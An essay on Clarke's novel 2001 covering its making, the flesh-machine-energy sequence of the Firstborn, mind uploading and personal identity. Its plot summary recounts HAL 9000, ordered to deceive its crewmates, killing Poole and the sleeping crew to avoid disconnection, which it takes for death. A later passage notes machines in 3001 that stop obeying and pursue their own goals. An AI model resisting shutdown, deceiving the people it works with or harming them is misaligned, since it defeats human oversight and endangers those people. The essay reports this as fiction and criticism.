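# From flesh to machine to energy: the evolution of mind in Arthur C. Clarke's 2001

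## The novel, its plot and where its aliens came from

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science-fiction novel by the English writer Arthur C. Clarke, published in July 1968, about three months after the release of Stanley Kubrick's film of the same name. In both, unseen aliens intervene twice in human history, first turning apes into tool users and later turning an astronaut into something more than human. Only the novel explains who the aliens are. In chapter 37, Clarke writes that they began as living creatures, moved their minds into machines, and later left the machines to become "pure energy". The passage raises the question of whether Clarke himself thought that intelligent machines are a stage mind passes through on the way to something else.

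Clarke (1917–2008) had a technical background. He taught radar in the Royal Air Force, took a degree in physics and mathematics, chaired the British Interplanetary Society, and in 1945 proposed the geostationary communications satellite. The online SF Encyclopedia's entry *Clarke, Arthur C* describes a "Clarke paradox": the writer whom readers most associated with technically exact science fiction was also strongly drawn to the mystical. Both tendencies are prominent in chapter 37 of *2001*.

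### Making the book and the film

Kubrick, then best known for the nuclear satire *Dr Strangelove*, wrote to Clarke in the spring of 1964 about making a good science-fiction film. By May they had settled on "The Sentinel", Clarke's 1948 short story about an alien artefact on the Moon. Clarke recalls in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* (1972), his book of diary extracts and discarded chapters, that Kubrick suggested writing a complete novel first and basing the script on it. But by Christmas 1964 they had only two thirds of a novel. It stopped as the hero entered the aliens' gateway, and they had only the vaguest idea of what he would find. After that they developed the novel and the screenplay together, and Clarke revised some chapters after watching footage based on earlier versions. He came to feel that both works should carry both names, with his first on the novel and Kubrick's first on the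 film.

Clarke thought he had finished the book in April 1966, but Kubrick disagreed and sent a memorandum of thirty-seven paragraphs in June. Kubrick then refused to sign the contract, although the publisher, Delacorte, had already set the type. Delacorte broke up the type, and New American Library published the novel two years later. The delay has caused some confusion about when Clarke wrote it. His diary records that he completed a first draft of the last chapters on January 17, 1966, so he can't have written the novel from the script after Kubrick had made the film, as SF Encyclopedia says.

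Clarke wrote the prose, but Kubrick read it line by line and argued with it. Most of his complaints were about explaining too much. He objected, for instance, that a literal account of how the aliens tested the apes "takes away all the magic". Kubrick is therefore unlikely to have asked for a chapter of alien history, and the explanation in chapter 37 is probably Clarke's own.

Kubrick did not want the film to explain the aliens. Its drafts relied on a narrator, but according to SF Encyclopedia's *2001* entry, Kubrick cut all the narration in the last three weeks before the press screening. The historian Robert Poole (2018), in *The Myth of Progress*, notes that Kubrick's advisers had thought the voiceovers essential to an obscure plot. Without them the film gives no account of the aliens, and for its first three months audiences could not look up the answer.

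### The plot

Three million years ago, in Africa, a band of starving man-apes finds a monolith. It is one of the slab-shaped machines that the aliens use to watch over and alter other species. The monolith probes their minds and drills them in simple skills, until one of them, Moon-Watcher, works out that he can kill an animal with a stone. The story then moves to the twenty-first century, when scientists on the Moon have dug up a second slab, jet black, with sides in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9. When sunlight falls on it for the first time since its burial, it sends a burst of radio energy towards Saturn.

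The spaceship *Discovery* follows the signal. (In the film the destination is Jupiter.) David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, three colleagues are in hibernation, and the computer HAL 9000 runs the ship. HAL and the three hibernating crew members know the purpose of the voyage, but HAL has orders to keep it from Bowman and Poole.

Those orders break HAL. Clarke explains in chapter 27 that HAL's makers designed it to deal in accurate information, and that it cannot reconcile this with deceiving the two men it works beside. It starts to make mistakes, and predicts a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be sound. Mission Control then suggests disconnecting it. HAL has never been unconscious and does not know that one can wake up again, so it takes disconnection to mean death. It kills Poole while he is working outside the ship. When Bowman starts to revive the sleeping crew members,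 HAL kills them by opening the airlocks and letting out the air. Bowman reaches an emergency shelter, puts on a spacesuit and pulls out HAL's memory blocks one at a time until nothing remains of its mind.

This conflict came late in the writing. The blogger mmcirvin (2023) notes in *Arthur C. Clarke, The Lost Worlds of 2001* that the ship's computer in the earlier drafts, Athena, is mostly helpful, and that the danger comes from accidents. At worst, Athena delays Bowman because its programming forbids it to let him leave the ship without a commander aboard.

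Bowman travels on alone to Japetus, a moon of Saturn that astronomers usually spell Iapetus. A giant monolith, the Star Gate, stands on its surface and will carry him across the galaxy. Chapter 37 comes just before Bowman goes down to look at it.

### The name "Firstborn"

The aliens who made the monoliths have no name in the 1968 novel. Readers often call them the Firstborn, and many assume the name comes from that book, but Clarke introduced it in the prologue to *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997), the last of three sequels. The first two, *2010* (1982) and *2061* (1988), do not appear to use it either, though confirming this would take a word search of both. Clarke also used the name in *A Time Odyssey*, a later trilogy written with Stephen Baxter, whose third volume is titled *Firstborn* (2007) and whose aliens are out to exterminate humanity. The name is still convenient for the aliens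 of the 1968 novel, provided that readers don't assume details from the later books apply to them.

### The aliens in the drafts

Machines were among the first ideas for the aliens. On May 28, 1964, the day he signed his agreement with Kubrick, Clarke suggested that they might be "machines who regard organic life as a hideous disease". Kubrick thought this was cute. The idea differs from chapter 37, since nothing in the suggestion implies that these machines had ever been flesh. Other proposals were made and dropped that autumn. In one, the people at the end of the journey were humans who had been collected from Earth a hundred thousand years before. In another, by Kubrick, robots built a Victorian setting to put the astronauts at ease.

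The version that Clarke worked out most fully has a flesh-and-blood alien called Clindar. He is over seven feet tall and hairless, with six fingers on each hand and a body temperature of almost 105 degrees Fahrenheit. He lands in prehistoric Africa, leaves dead gazelles outside the man-apes' cave until they trust him, and teaches Moon-Watcher to use a club by beating a hyena to death in front of him. He is immortal only in the sense that his doctors can repair him, provided some of his body remains. Clarke had written much the same encounter in a 1950 short story, which he said greatly influenced his early thinking about *2001*.

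In a draft chapter called "Reunion", Clindar meets the astronauts three million years later, when not one atom of his old body remains. His body is now a "temporary garment" for his intelligence, which has worn many other shapes for special missions. One brain cannot hold three million years of memories, so he keeps them in a vast store that rings his planet and loads them back when he wants them. This is perhaps half of a machine stage, because a machine holds most of his memories but he still thinks with a brain and enjoys having a garden and a fish pond.

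Oddly, the human characters in the drafts take the idea further. Bruno Forster, who designs robots, privately regards them as a new species, free of the limits of organic evolution, that will one day outthink its makers. He can also imagine a practically immortal automaton with its memories stored in crystal. At a party in Washington, an official sketches the most efficient body that biologists could devise for an intelligent alien, with four eyes, no neck, and nostrils beside the lungs. The astronomer Kaminski takes the pad and shades out the mouth and nostrils. He says a really advanced creature would have no use for them, because food and oxygen only supply energy, and supply it badly. Chapter 32 of the finished novel takes a similar argument much further.

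The aliens lost their bodies partly because of a production problem. For a long time Clarke and Kubrick expected to show an alien on screen, probably one fairly close to human shape, and they worried about make-up and about making just another monster movie. After many experiments they sidestepped the issue in both film and novel, which Clarke thought was clearly the right decision. By October 1965 he was referring in his diary to whatever is waiting for Bowman as "the Cosmic Consciousness", a description that does not seem to fit Clindar.

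The limits of 1960s make-up explain why nobody sees the Firstborn, but not why chapter 37 describes them as bodiless beings who were once machines. Kubrick could keep his aliens off the screen without deciding what they were made of, so Clarke had no practical need to give them that history.

### Where the idea came from

Clarke had read a very similar idea in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which the physicist J. D. Bernal tried to work out the long-term future of the human species. Bernal imagined people who live out an ordinary life in the body and then have surgeons move the brain into a small cylinder, which keeps it alive and connects it to mechanical limbs and senses. These brains could be wired together and would in time form compound minds that outlast any of their members. In the most distant future, Bernal pictured humanity spread through space as clouds of atoms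 that communicate by radiation, "ultimately perhaps resolving itself entirely into light".

Bernal's book contains all three of Clarke's stages in the same order. It also matches a detail of the middle stage in chapter 37, where the aliens move their brains into machines first and their thoughts alone only later. Clarke knew the book and called it the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made. His praise does not establish that chapter 37 came from Bernal, but no other likely source comes as close.

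Clarke did acknowledge his debt to the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon. He said that no other book had influenced his life more than Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930). The historian Poole quotes a talk that Stapledon gave in 1948 to Clarke and other members of the British Interplanetary Society. Clarke mainly took the scale of his story from Stapledon. *Last and First Men* follows eighteen human species over two billion years, and in *Star Maker* (1937) minds join up across whole galaxies. The earlier novel has something like a machine stage, in which one species breeds enormous brains that live inside buildings and depend on machinery to survive. But these brains become dissatisfied with their existence and design a new species with ordinary bodies to replace them, whereas in Bernal's and Clarke's sequences the machine stage leads on to light.

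Other writers were also using bodiless minds by the 1960s. SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* entry mentions a 1965 Isaac Asimov story in which humans who have become energy beings mourn the bodies they gave up. The story resembles *2001*, but nothing else connects the two.

Clarke and Kubrick also considered at least one of Clarke's own earlier novels as a source. In May 1965 Kubrick wanted to borrow a theme from *Childhood's End* (1953), in which devil-shaped aliens called the Overlords supervise the last generation of ordinary humans. The children of that generation merge into the Overmind, a union of many races that has left "the tyranny of matter" behind, a phrase Clarke used again in chapter 37 of *2001*. *Childhood's End* has no machine stage, though. The children go straight from flesh to the Overmind without technology, while the Overlords, who have mastered technology completely,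 can never follow them.

In *The City and the Stars* (1956), the central computer of the city of Diaspar stores citizens as patterns, often for many thousands of years, and then builds each of them a new adult body. The novel also includes Vanamonde, a mind without a body, which the races of a vanished galactic empire made after their first attempt went insane. Clarke therefore had both of the later stages, the mind in a machine and the mind without a body, in a single book twelve years before *2001*. He had not yet made one lead to the other, since the citizens always return to flesh and Vanamonde never had a body.

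## From flesh to machine to energy: what chapters 32 and 37 say

Clarke sets out the three-stage sequence (living body, then machine, then pure energy) twice in the novel. Scientists on Earth guess at it in chapter 32, and the narrator tells it as the history of the Firstborn in chapter 37. Most of the argument is in chapter 32, because the scientists give reasons for their guess while the narrator gives very few.

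### The guess in chapter 32

By chapter 32 Bowman is alone on *Discovery*, following the secret debates on Earth about who buried the monolith on the Moon. Physicists disagree about whether anyone could cross the distance between stars, and biologists about what intelligent aliens would look like. Some biologists expect two arms, two legs and a head on top, with perhaps a sixth finger. Others consider the human body a "bizarre piece of improvisation" that chance could easily have made differently.

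Another group doubts that advanced beings would have organic bodies. Bodies get ill, have accidents and die, so any species that knew how would replace its parts with metal and plastic. The brain might last for a while, controlling mechanical limbs and observing through electronic senses, but eventually it might be replaced too. A few "mystically inclined biologists" go further and suggest that mind would free itself from matter, and that the robot body is only a stepping-stone to what people once called "spirit". Clarke ends the chapter by saying that if there is anything beyond spirit, "its name could only be God."

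In the novel, these ideas belong to unnamed thinkers whose views reach Bowman from Earth, so they are not quite Clarke's own predictions. Clarke also distances himself slightly from the boldest thinkers by calling them mystical. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* nevertheless introduces the passage with the words "For humans, Clarke wrote".

The thinkers' first argument extrapolates from medicine. In Clarke's twenty-first century, millions of people live with artificial limbs, kidneys, lungs and hearts, and he writes that this process could have "only one conclusion". That inference is too quick, because a heart is a pump and a kidney is a filter, and a surgeon can replace either without knowing anything about the patient's memories. Success with those organs is therefore weak evidence that the brain can be replaced too.

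Their second argument deals with the brain directly. Clarke writes that it is not essential as the seat of consciousness, since "the development of electronic intelligence had proved that". Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

1. Electronic machines such as HAL are intelligent.
2. Anything intelligent in that way is conscious.
3. These machines have no organic brain.
4. So consciousness does not need an organic brain.
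5. So a mind that began in a brain could leave it and live in a machine.

Clarke doesn't state the second step, and it is open to doubt. In chapter 16 HAL passes the Turing test, in which a machine counts as thinking if people conversing with it can't tell its answers from a human's. But a machine might pass this test without feeling anything. This matters less within the novel, because Clarke describes HAL's guilt and fear from the inside. Whether real machines can feel is still an open question, even though capable AI systems now exist. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that no theory of consciousness is yet good enough for us to trust any measurement of it. Even a theory that worked for human brains might not apply to machines.

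The fifth step doesn't follow even if the first four are true. Aircraft prove that flight doesn't require feathers, but they don't show how to turn a bird into an aircraft. HAL's mind was in a machine from the start, so it was never transferred. To move an existing mind, someone would have to record whatever in the brain makes it that mind and rebuild it in the new medium. Even then, the result might not be the same person. A conscious HAL would remove one objection to mind transfer, that no machine could support a mind.

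### The history in chapter 37

Chapter 37, "Experiment", is about six hundred words long and has no human characters. It begins with the Star Gate, which has waited three million years, then turns to the beings who made it. They were flesh and blood, though nothing like humans, and they felt awe, wonder and loneliness when they looked out into space. On their travels they often saw intelligence appear and die out. Nothing in the galaxy seemed more precious to them than Mind (the capital is Clarke's), so they encouraged it everywhere. Clarke compares them to farmers who sowed and sometimes reaped, and adds that sometimes, "dispassionately, they had to weed." He doesn't explain the weeding, but the obvious meaning is that they destroyed some species for the sake of others. If so, they valued mind in general more than the particular creatures that had it.

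The Firstborn's survey ship reached the solar system after a voyage of a thousand years. They studied life on Earth, altered many species and left, knowing that they would never return and that the results would take at least a million years. Machines stayed behind to continue the work. The Firstborn "were not yet immortal" then, so they were still living creatures when their monolith trained Moon-Watcher, and both their later changes happened within the next three million years.

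The Firstborn first changed form once their machines were better than their bodies, when "it was time to move". Clarke does not mention any debate, or any Firstborn who preferred to stay as they were. They moved first their brains and later "their thoughts alone" into new homes of metal and plastic. They no longer needed to build ships, because they now "were spaceships" themselves.

Clarke calls them Machine-entities in this period. Unlike the other machines in the book, they were once animals. HAL never had a body of flesh, and the Star Gate, as Clarke explains in chapter 38, is not alive and cannot feel excitement or disappointment. In chapter 37 the builders become the machines, so the chapter doesn't fit the successor view, in which intelligent machines take over from the species that built them.

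The age of the Machine-entities "swiftly passed". Clarke gives no figure, but it can't have lasted more than three million years. It ended when their own research found a way to store their knowledge "in the structure of space itself" and their thoughts in "frozen lattices of light", so that they could become "creatures of radiation". The next sentence begins "Into pure energy, therefore", so they apparently made this move, like the first, simply because they could.

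On a thousand worlds the abandoned machine bodies twitched in a "mindless dance of death" and then rusted. The word "mindless" suggests Clarke assumes that a mind can move out of a body entirely. If the Firstborn had copied themselves instead, the machines would still have contained thinking beings.

Much of this repeats chapter 32. In both chapters the body is the mind's home, the replacement is metal and plastic, and the brain is the last organ to be replaced. But the narrator reports as fact what the scientists only speculated about, so their "would" and "might" give way to "transferred" and "transformed". Clarke settles other disputes from chapter 32 in the same way. Some scientists had suggested that certain creatures might find a thousand-year voyage only slightly boring, and the survey ship's voyage had lasted a thousand years. Those who expected humanoids were wrong, and the mystics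 were right, at least about everything short of God. Bowman doesn't know these answers at the time, so only the reader can compare them with the guesses.

Clarke describes evolution inconsistently, as "blind" in chapter 32 and as "driving toward new goals" in chapter 37. Natural selection has no goals, and the Firstborn engineered their later forms rather than reaching them by natural selection. By calling the whole process evolution, Clarke makes the move into machines look like normal development for any intelligent species, although he has described only one species that did it.

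### Could a mind move into a machine?

The research field closest to mind transfer is whole brain emulation, the attempt to build a working computer model of a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the right behaviour by any means, while an emulation produces it through the same internal causes as the original. Transferring "thoughts alone", as Clarke describes, would need an emulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

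To make a computer model of a person's brain, researchers first record its activity while the person is alive. Once the person has died, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and trace every neuron and connection. They then fit the model to both sets of data. Anyone who followed this route would die, and a model of them would start running some time later, whereas the Firstborn themselves moved into machines.

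The work is at an early stage. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, usually at speeds too slow to catch individual nerve impulses. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show the connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost more than eight trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

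Missing information may be a bigger problem than money. *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Models can reproduce some of its behaviour, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, points out in the McGovern Institute article that nobody has yet emulated its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. It leaves out, for example, much of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another.

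The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, controlling a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that this fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience. One of the Firstborn transferred this way might be able to steer a spaceship but could not form memories of the journey.

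Work on the human brain is more tentative. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model trained to match recordings might also be only a simulation, in Zanichelli's sense. The nearest current proposal to Clarke's earlier step, in which the brain itself goes into a new body, is probably the head transplant, though that would still leave the brain in a body of flesh. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) includes it alongside uploading.

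None of this makes mind transfer impossible. In the McGovern Institute article, MIT professor Ila Fiete thinks it could be possible, while Alan Jasanoff, also an MIT professor, finds it hard to imagine how anyone would do it with current knowledge. Jasanoff adds that even a complete map of the brain would not easily explain why people have experiences at all. Researchers can at least work towards Clarke's machine stage, but not towards the energy stage that follows.

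### Could a mind become "pure energy"?

Taken literally, the phrase doesn't mean much. Energy is a quantity that physical systems have, like mass or momentum. A moving ball, a stretched spring and a beam of light all have energy, but if you take them away, no energy is left to make a creature from. Writers who use the phrase usually mean light or some other radiation, and Clarke's "creatures of radiation" suggests he did too.

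Light is at least physical and can carry information. But a mind also needs to hold a memory in place and let one part of itself affect another, and light in empty space does neither well. It never stops moving, and it spreads out. A laser beam spreads at an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by π times its starting radius. For a green beam that starts with a radius of one metre, that is less than a five-millionth of a radian, yet after one light-year the beam would be about twice as wide as the Sun. Two beams that cross in empty space pass through each other almost unchanged, so one cannot switch the other on or off, as the parts of a computer must. Engineers who compute with light use matter to make the beams interact.

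Clarke may have seen part of this difficulty, because a "frozen lattice" stays in place. Physicists can make lattices of light by crossing laser beams to form a fixed pattern of bright and dark spots. In 2001, physicists at Harvard also stopped a pulse of light in a gas and then released it. But the lattice lasts only while the lasers are running, and the stopped pulse survived as a pattern in the atoms of the gas. Both depend on matter, which the Firstborn were trying to escape.

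A more promising version would use gravity. The physicists in chapter 32 talk about "Wormholes in space", a phrase that Clarke credits to a Princeton mathematician. The word "wormhole" comes from John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had also proposed the "geon" in 1955. A geon is a body of light so intense that its own gravity holds it together. Wheeler hoped to explain matter itself as curved empty space, which is close to the idea of storing knowledge in the structure of space. There is no evidence that Clarke was thinking of geons, but they are about the best candidate in the physics of his day. Nobody has ever observed a geon, and one would probably leak away or collapse. The smallest that Wheeler could describe without quantum theory would weigh as much as several hundred thousand suns, which is hard to reconcile with beings who "sink like a subtle mist" through space.

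The most charitable reading is that the Firstborn found some unknown medium to fill the role that matter fills for everyone else. They would then be free of metal and flesh but still depend on something physical.

### The religious reading

Without the technology, this is the old story of a soul that leaves its mortal body to decay and becomes an immortal being that watches over the living. Clarke invites the comparison. His biologists in chapter 32 draw on "the beliefs of many religions", and in chapter 37 the Firstborn have "godlike powers" and are "beyond the reach of time". The "tyranny of matter" is close to the ancient Gnostic belief that the material world is a prison for the spirit. Even the farming resembles a parable in Matthew's gospel, in which weeds grow among the wheat until the harvest and are then burned.

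Lienkaemper makes a similar point about real proposals for uploading, which she calls a "secular repackaging" of the immortal soul. She says she is her body as much as her thoughts. If she is right, the trouble with the three-stage sequence starts with the word "homes", which implies that a mind is separate from its body and can move out of it.

The secular reply is that nothing supernatural happens in chapter 37. The Firstborn began in the "warm slime" of a sea and gained their powers by experiment. They did not create the universe, life or mind, and they found mind already beginning to appear on other worlds. They also make mistakes. In *2010* (1982), Clarke writes that they have not reached "the stupefying boredom of absolute omnipotence" and that the remains of their failed experiments are scattered across the universe.

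The secular reading fits the events better, but it has more trouble explaining the style. Clarke could have told the same history in plain technical language, and he chose to make it sound like scripture. He probably wanted readers to feel something like religious awe at beings who had transformed themselves through engineering. The phrase "beyond the reach of time" is the hardest to explain in secular terms, since radiation, like matter, is subject to entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

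### What Clarke changed in the sequels

Clarke used the passage twice more. He reprinted it almost word for word in chapter 51 of *2010*, changing a few phrases and cutting the opening lines about the Star Gate circling Saturn, since the sequel follows the film in setting these events at Jupiter. The version in the prologue to *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997) differs much more.

| *2001* (1968) and *2010* (1982) | *3001* (1997) |
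|---|---|
| New homes of metal and plastic | New homes of metal and gemstone |
| The empty shells crumble into rust | They crumble into dust |
| The Firstborn can become "creatures of radiation" | Clarke cuts the sentence but moves its phrase "tyranny of matter" further down |
| They are "beyond the reach of time" and have "godlike powers" | Clarke cuts both phrases |
| The Firstborn watch over their old experiments | Their instruments do the watching |

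Some of these changes look like simple repairs. Plastic does not rust, and it probably sounded less futuristic in 1997 than it had in 1968. Clarke also updated the death of the dinosaurs, which he now attributes to a "random hammerblow from space", an explanation scientists proposed in 1980. He may have cut the "creatures of radiation" for a similar reason, since that was the most specific claim in the passage and the easiest for a physicist to fault. But he kept "pure energy" and the "frozen lattices of light", which are no easier to defend, so he may just have been shortening the text. Cutting "godlike powers" makes the prologue a little less religious, although he now capitalizes "Lords" in "Lords of the Galaxy".

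The biggest change comes at the end. In the two earlier versions the Firstborn still watch over the experiments themselves, but in *3001* they have left this to their instruments, which are made of matter and wear out. The instruments no longer always obey, and some have "sought goals of their own". The Firstborn's minds still pass through machines and leave them behind, but in this version other machines, which never held those minds, carry on without them.

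## How Bowman becomes the Star Child

Chapter 37 covers the Firstborn's changes in a few sentences, without naming any individual. At the end of the novel, Clarke follows one man, David Bowman, through much the same change. The Star Gate has carried Bowman to a double star twenty thousand light-years from Earth, where he finds a hotel suite his hosts have copied from television programmes. He goes to bed and falls asleep for the last time.

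### What happens in chapters 45 to 47

In chapter 45 the furniture dissolves, leaving only the bed and the walls that shield Bowman from the fires outside. Something enters his mind. He sees an endless grid of dark threads with points of light moving along them, which reminds him of a slice of human brain he once saw under a microscope, and he believes he is watching a gigantic mind. Then his life plays backwards like a tape, faster and faster, from the hotel suite through the voyage and his last conversation with HAL to his childhood. He loses knowledge and experience as it rewinds, but Clarke writes that nothing is really lost, because everything Bowman has ever been is going into "safer keeping". Clarke adds, "Even as one David Bowman ceased to exist, another became immortal." The chapter ends with a baby opening its eyes and crying.

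In chapter 46, a crystal monolith takes shape in front of the baby. Clarke describes its moving lights in nearly the words he used in chapter 2 for the monolith that trained the man-apes. He explains that the lights are only "a toy to distract the senses" while the real work goes on deeper in the mind. The work is quick this time because whoever is doing it has had three million years to learn and has much finer material. The walls vanish, and the red sun burns up Bowman's space pod and clothes without hurting the child. He can now perceive the whole galaxy at once and cross it without the Star Gate. The thought of living for ever terrifies him until he remembers that he will never be alone.

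In chapter 47 the Star Child arrives above Earth and sets off radar alarms. He detonates the nuclear bombs in orbit and then waits, unsure what to do next.

### Does he skip the machine stage?

On the simplest reading, Bowman goes from flesh towards energy and skips the machine stage. His brain is never put into a metal body, and he never roams the stars as a spaceship. By the time he arrives, the Firstborn have long known how to preserve thoughts in light, and they can give him the benefit of that knowledge directly, much as countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones.

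The other reading is that the monolith supplies Bowman's machine stage. It is certainly a machine, and it redesigns his mind. It could also explain where his memories go during the change. At the end of chapter 45 the adult's memories have drained away and the baby behaves like a newborn. Yet in chapter 46 the child knows that he has crossed a dark band of the galaxy before, which he did as an adult on the way out. In between, his memories must have been stored outside his head. If they were in the monolith, his mind did spend a short time in a machine, though only as a recording.

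Bowman's memories probably went straight into storage like the Firstborn's, without passing through the monolith. Just before his memories start to go, he sees a mind of "crystalline planes and lattices" and moving light, much like the "frozen lattices of light" where the Firstborn keep their own thoughts. The monolith appears only after the transfer is over. It then works on Bowman as a surgical robot might work on a patient, which doesn't make him a machine.

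Bowman hasn't reached the energy stage either. Clarke writes that he still needs "this shell of matter" for a little while as the focus of his powers. He will remain a baby until he chooses another form or has "passed beyond the necessities of matter". In chapter 37, Clarke also calls the machine bodies that the Firstborn abandoned "shells". The infant's body seems to serve Bowman as those machines served the Firstborn, by giving a mind somewhere durable to live until it can manage without a body.

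If so, the three-stage sequence works better as a history of technology than as a rule about individual minds. The Firstborn had to go through the machine stage to learn how to exist as energy, but someone they help later, like Bowman, can skip it.

### Why a baby?

It would be unwise to read too much into the infant's body, because Clarke thought of the baby before he had a reason for it. In late August 1965, he expected the novel to end with Bowman standing beside an alien ship. On October 1, Clarke wrote in his log that Kubrick had phoned with another ending, and that he had left the written version at Kubrick's house. He wondered whether leaving it there was "unconscious rejection".

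Two days later Kubrick was still worried. Clarke went through his latest ideas with him on the telephone, and one "suddenly clicked": Bowman would regress to infancy, and the audience would see him at the end as a baby in orbit. Kubrick rang back later, still enthusiastic. Clarke did not find what he called a logical reason for this until October 5, when he decided that the baby is Bowman's image of himself at this stage of his development. He added that the Cosmic Consciousness might have a sense of humour. Kubrick "wasn't too impressed", but Clarke was happy with the explanation and put it in the novel, where the child's body is "his mind's present image of itself".

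So the remark about the shell of matter is there at least partly to justify a striking picture. Clarke may not have been thinking about the three stages when he made Bowman a baby.

### Is the Star Child still Bowman?

Clarke's sentence about one Bowman ceasing and another becoming immortal leaves it unclear whether Bowman dies. "Another" suggests that the first Bowman died and a second replaced him. But if everything Bowman ever was has moved to safer keeping, it is hard to say what died. Philosophers call this the problem of personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person as someone who existed earlier.

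John Locke argued in 1694 that consciousness, above all memory, makes someone the same person over time. You are whoever did the things you can remember doing from the inside. By that test the Star Child is Bowman, because he remembers Bowman's journey. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with the story of an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten it. On Locke's test the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is absurd. Locke's modern followers avoid this by counting chains of overlapping memories and other mental links. The crying baby is still a problem for them, since it apparently remembers nothing. They would have to say that a stored record of the memories can keep the chain unbroken until someone wakes up with them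 again.

Animalists, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, reject the whole approach and hold that each of us is a human organism, which lasts only as long as it stays alive. Clarke doesn't explain whether Bowman's adult body shrinks into the baby's or whether a new body replaces it. It may not matter, because an indestructible body that takes its shape from a mind's image of itself is hardly a human organism. The animalist should conclude that Bowman died at the double star. For people who believe in souls, the answer depends on whether Bowman's soul made the journey too, and even a complete set of his memories couldn't prove that it did.

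If the Firstborn had copied Bowman's memories without draining them from him, he would have woken up in the hotel bed, and a second being elsewhere would have remembered going to sleep in it. They could not both be the man who went to sleep, because there would be two of them. Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that what matters in survival is that someone in the future carries on your memories, character and intentions, not that they are the same person as you. In his view, once you know how much of these has carried on, there is no further fact about whether the person is "really" you. Parfit could accept both halves of Clarke's sentence as descriptions of a single event.

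This reading is probably the most useful, though it leaves open how much of Bowman survives. He keeps his memories but shows little sign of his old attachments. He sees Earth as a "glittering toy" and doesn't think of anyone he knew there. Clarke now refers to the adult Bowman as "an entity who had called himself David Bowman". In *2010*, Clarke makes him more recognizable by having him visit his mother and a former girlfriend.

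The film makes Bowman's survival look less likely than the novel does. In a 1970 interview quoted by the historian Poole, Kubrick said that Bowman passes from middle age through old age to death and is then reborn as "a star child, an angel, a superman". Bowman grows old and dies on screen, whereas in the novel he grows younger and there is no deathbed. The film also doesn't mention stored memories.

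### Has he come to save humanity or to judge it?

After the bombs go off, Clarke ends the novel by describing the Star Child in almost exactly the same words he uses for Moon-Watcher at the end of chapter 5. In that earlier scene, Moon-Watcher has just crossed the river and killed the leader of a rival band, using a leopard's head stuck on a branch. He is "master of the world" and is not quite sure what to do next, but he will think of something.

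A discarded draft in *The Lost Worlds of 2001* makes the comparison more bluntly. When a crystal cube hypnotizes Bowman in his spaceship, Clarke calls him "the hominid" and the ship his "metal cave". In his 1982 epilogue to *2001*, Clarke recalled thinking that the repeated ending ruled out a sequel. He wrote that expecting him to describe the next stage of human evolution was as absurd as asking Moon-Watcher to describe Bowman's world.

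The comparison can be hopeful or alarming. Moon-Watcher and his descendants think of better weapons. Chapter 6 follows these weapons from the spear to the guided missile, and Clarke ends it by warning that man is living on "borrowed time" for as long as they exist. In the novel's twenty-first century, thirty-eight countries have nuclear weapons, and China is offering small nations fifty warheads for under $200 million. On a hopeful reading, the Star Child finishes what Moon-Watcher began, because his first act on returning is to get rid of bombs. But he also barely understands his new powers, and he first uses them to cause an enormous explosion.

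Clarke originally intended the hopeful version. Many readers thought the Star Child had destroyed Earth, but Clarke replied that this had never occurred to him. It seemed clear to him that the bombs had gone off harmlessly, though that is physically optimistic. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, which put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away, and crippled several satellites. An explosion that lit up half the globe would presumably do far more damage.

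Clarke then adds, "But now, I am not so sure." He notes that when Odysseus came home, he killed the suitors who had been wasting his estate, including one who pleaded that he had tried to stop the others. Clarke asks why people, who have "wasted and defiled" the Earth, should expect mercy from a returning Star Child. The epilogue, dated December 31, 1970, offers no new evidence from the story and is best read as a rebuke to his own generation. Still, the novel never promises mercy. The Firstborn sometimes weed out life they have cultivated, and in chapter 46 Clarke leaves open whether the child will be allowed a permanent place in his makers' design.

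Poole finds pessimism well before the ending, in both film and novel, where an outward message of progress covers a "pessimistic inner core." Preparations for nuclear war are further along than those for meeting aliens, the human characters are cold and deceitful, and humanity begins with weapons and killing.

Poole connects this with the widespread belief after 1945 that the atomic bomb had put mankind's future in doubt and that spaceflight was one of the few ways out. Scientists who searched for alien signals usually assumed that any civilization old enough to be heard must have survived its own nuclear age. Kubrick told *Playboy* that such aliens might even give humans guidelines for surviving theirs. Poole therefore calls the solution in *2001* optimistic, since contact with aliens saves humanity from its taste for war, though the apparent assumption that people could not have saved themselves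 is bleak.

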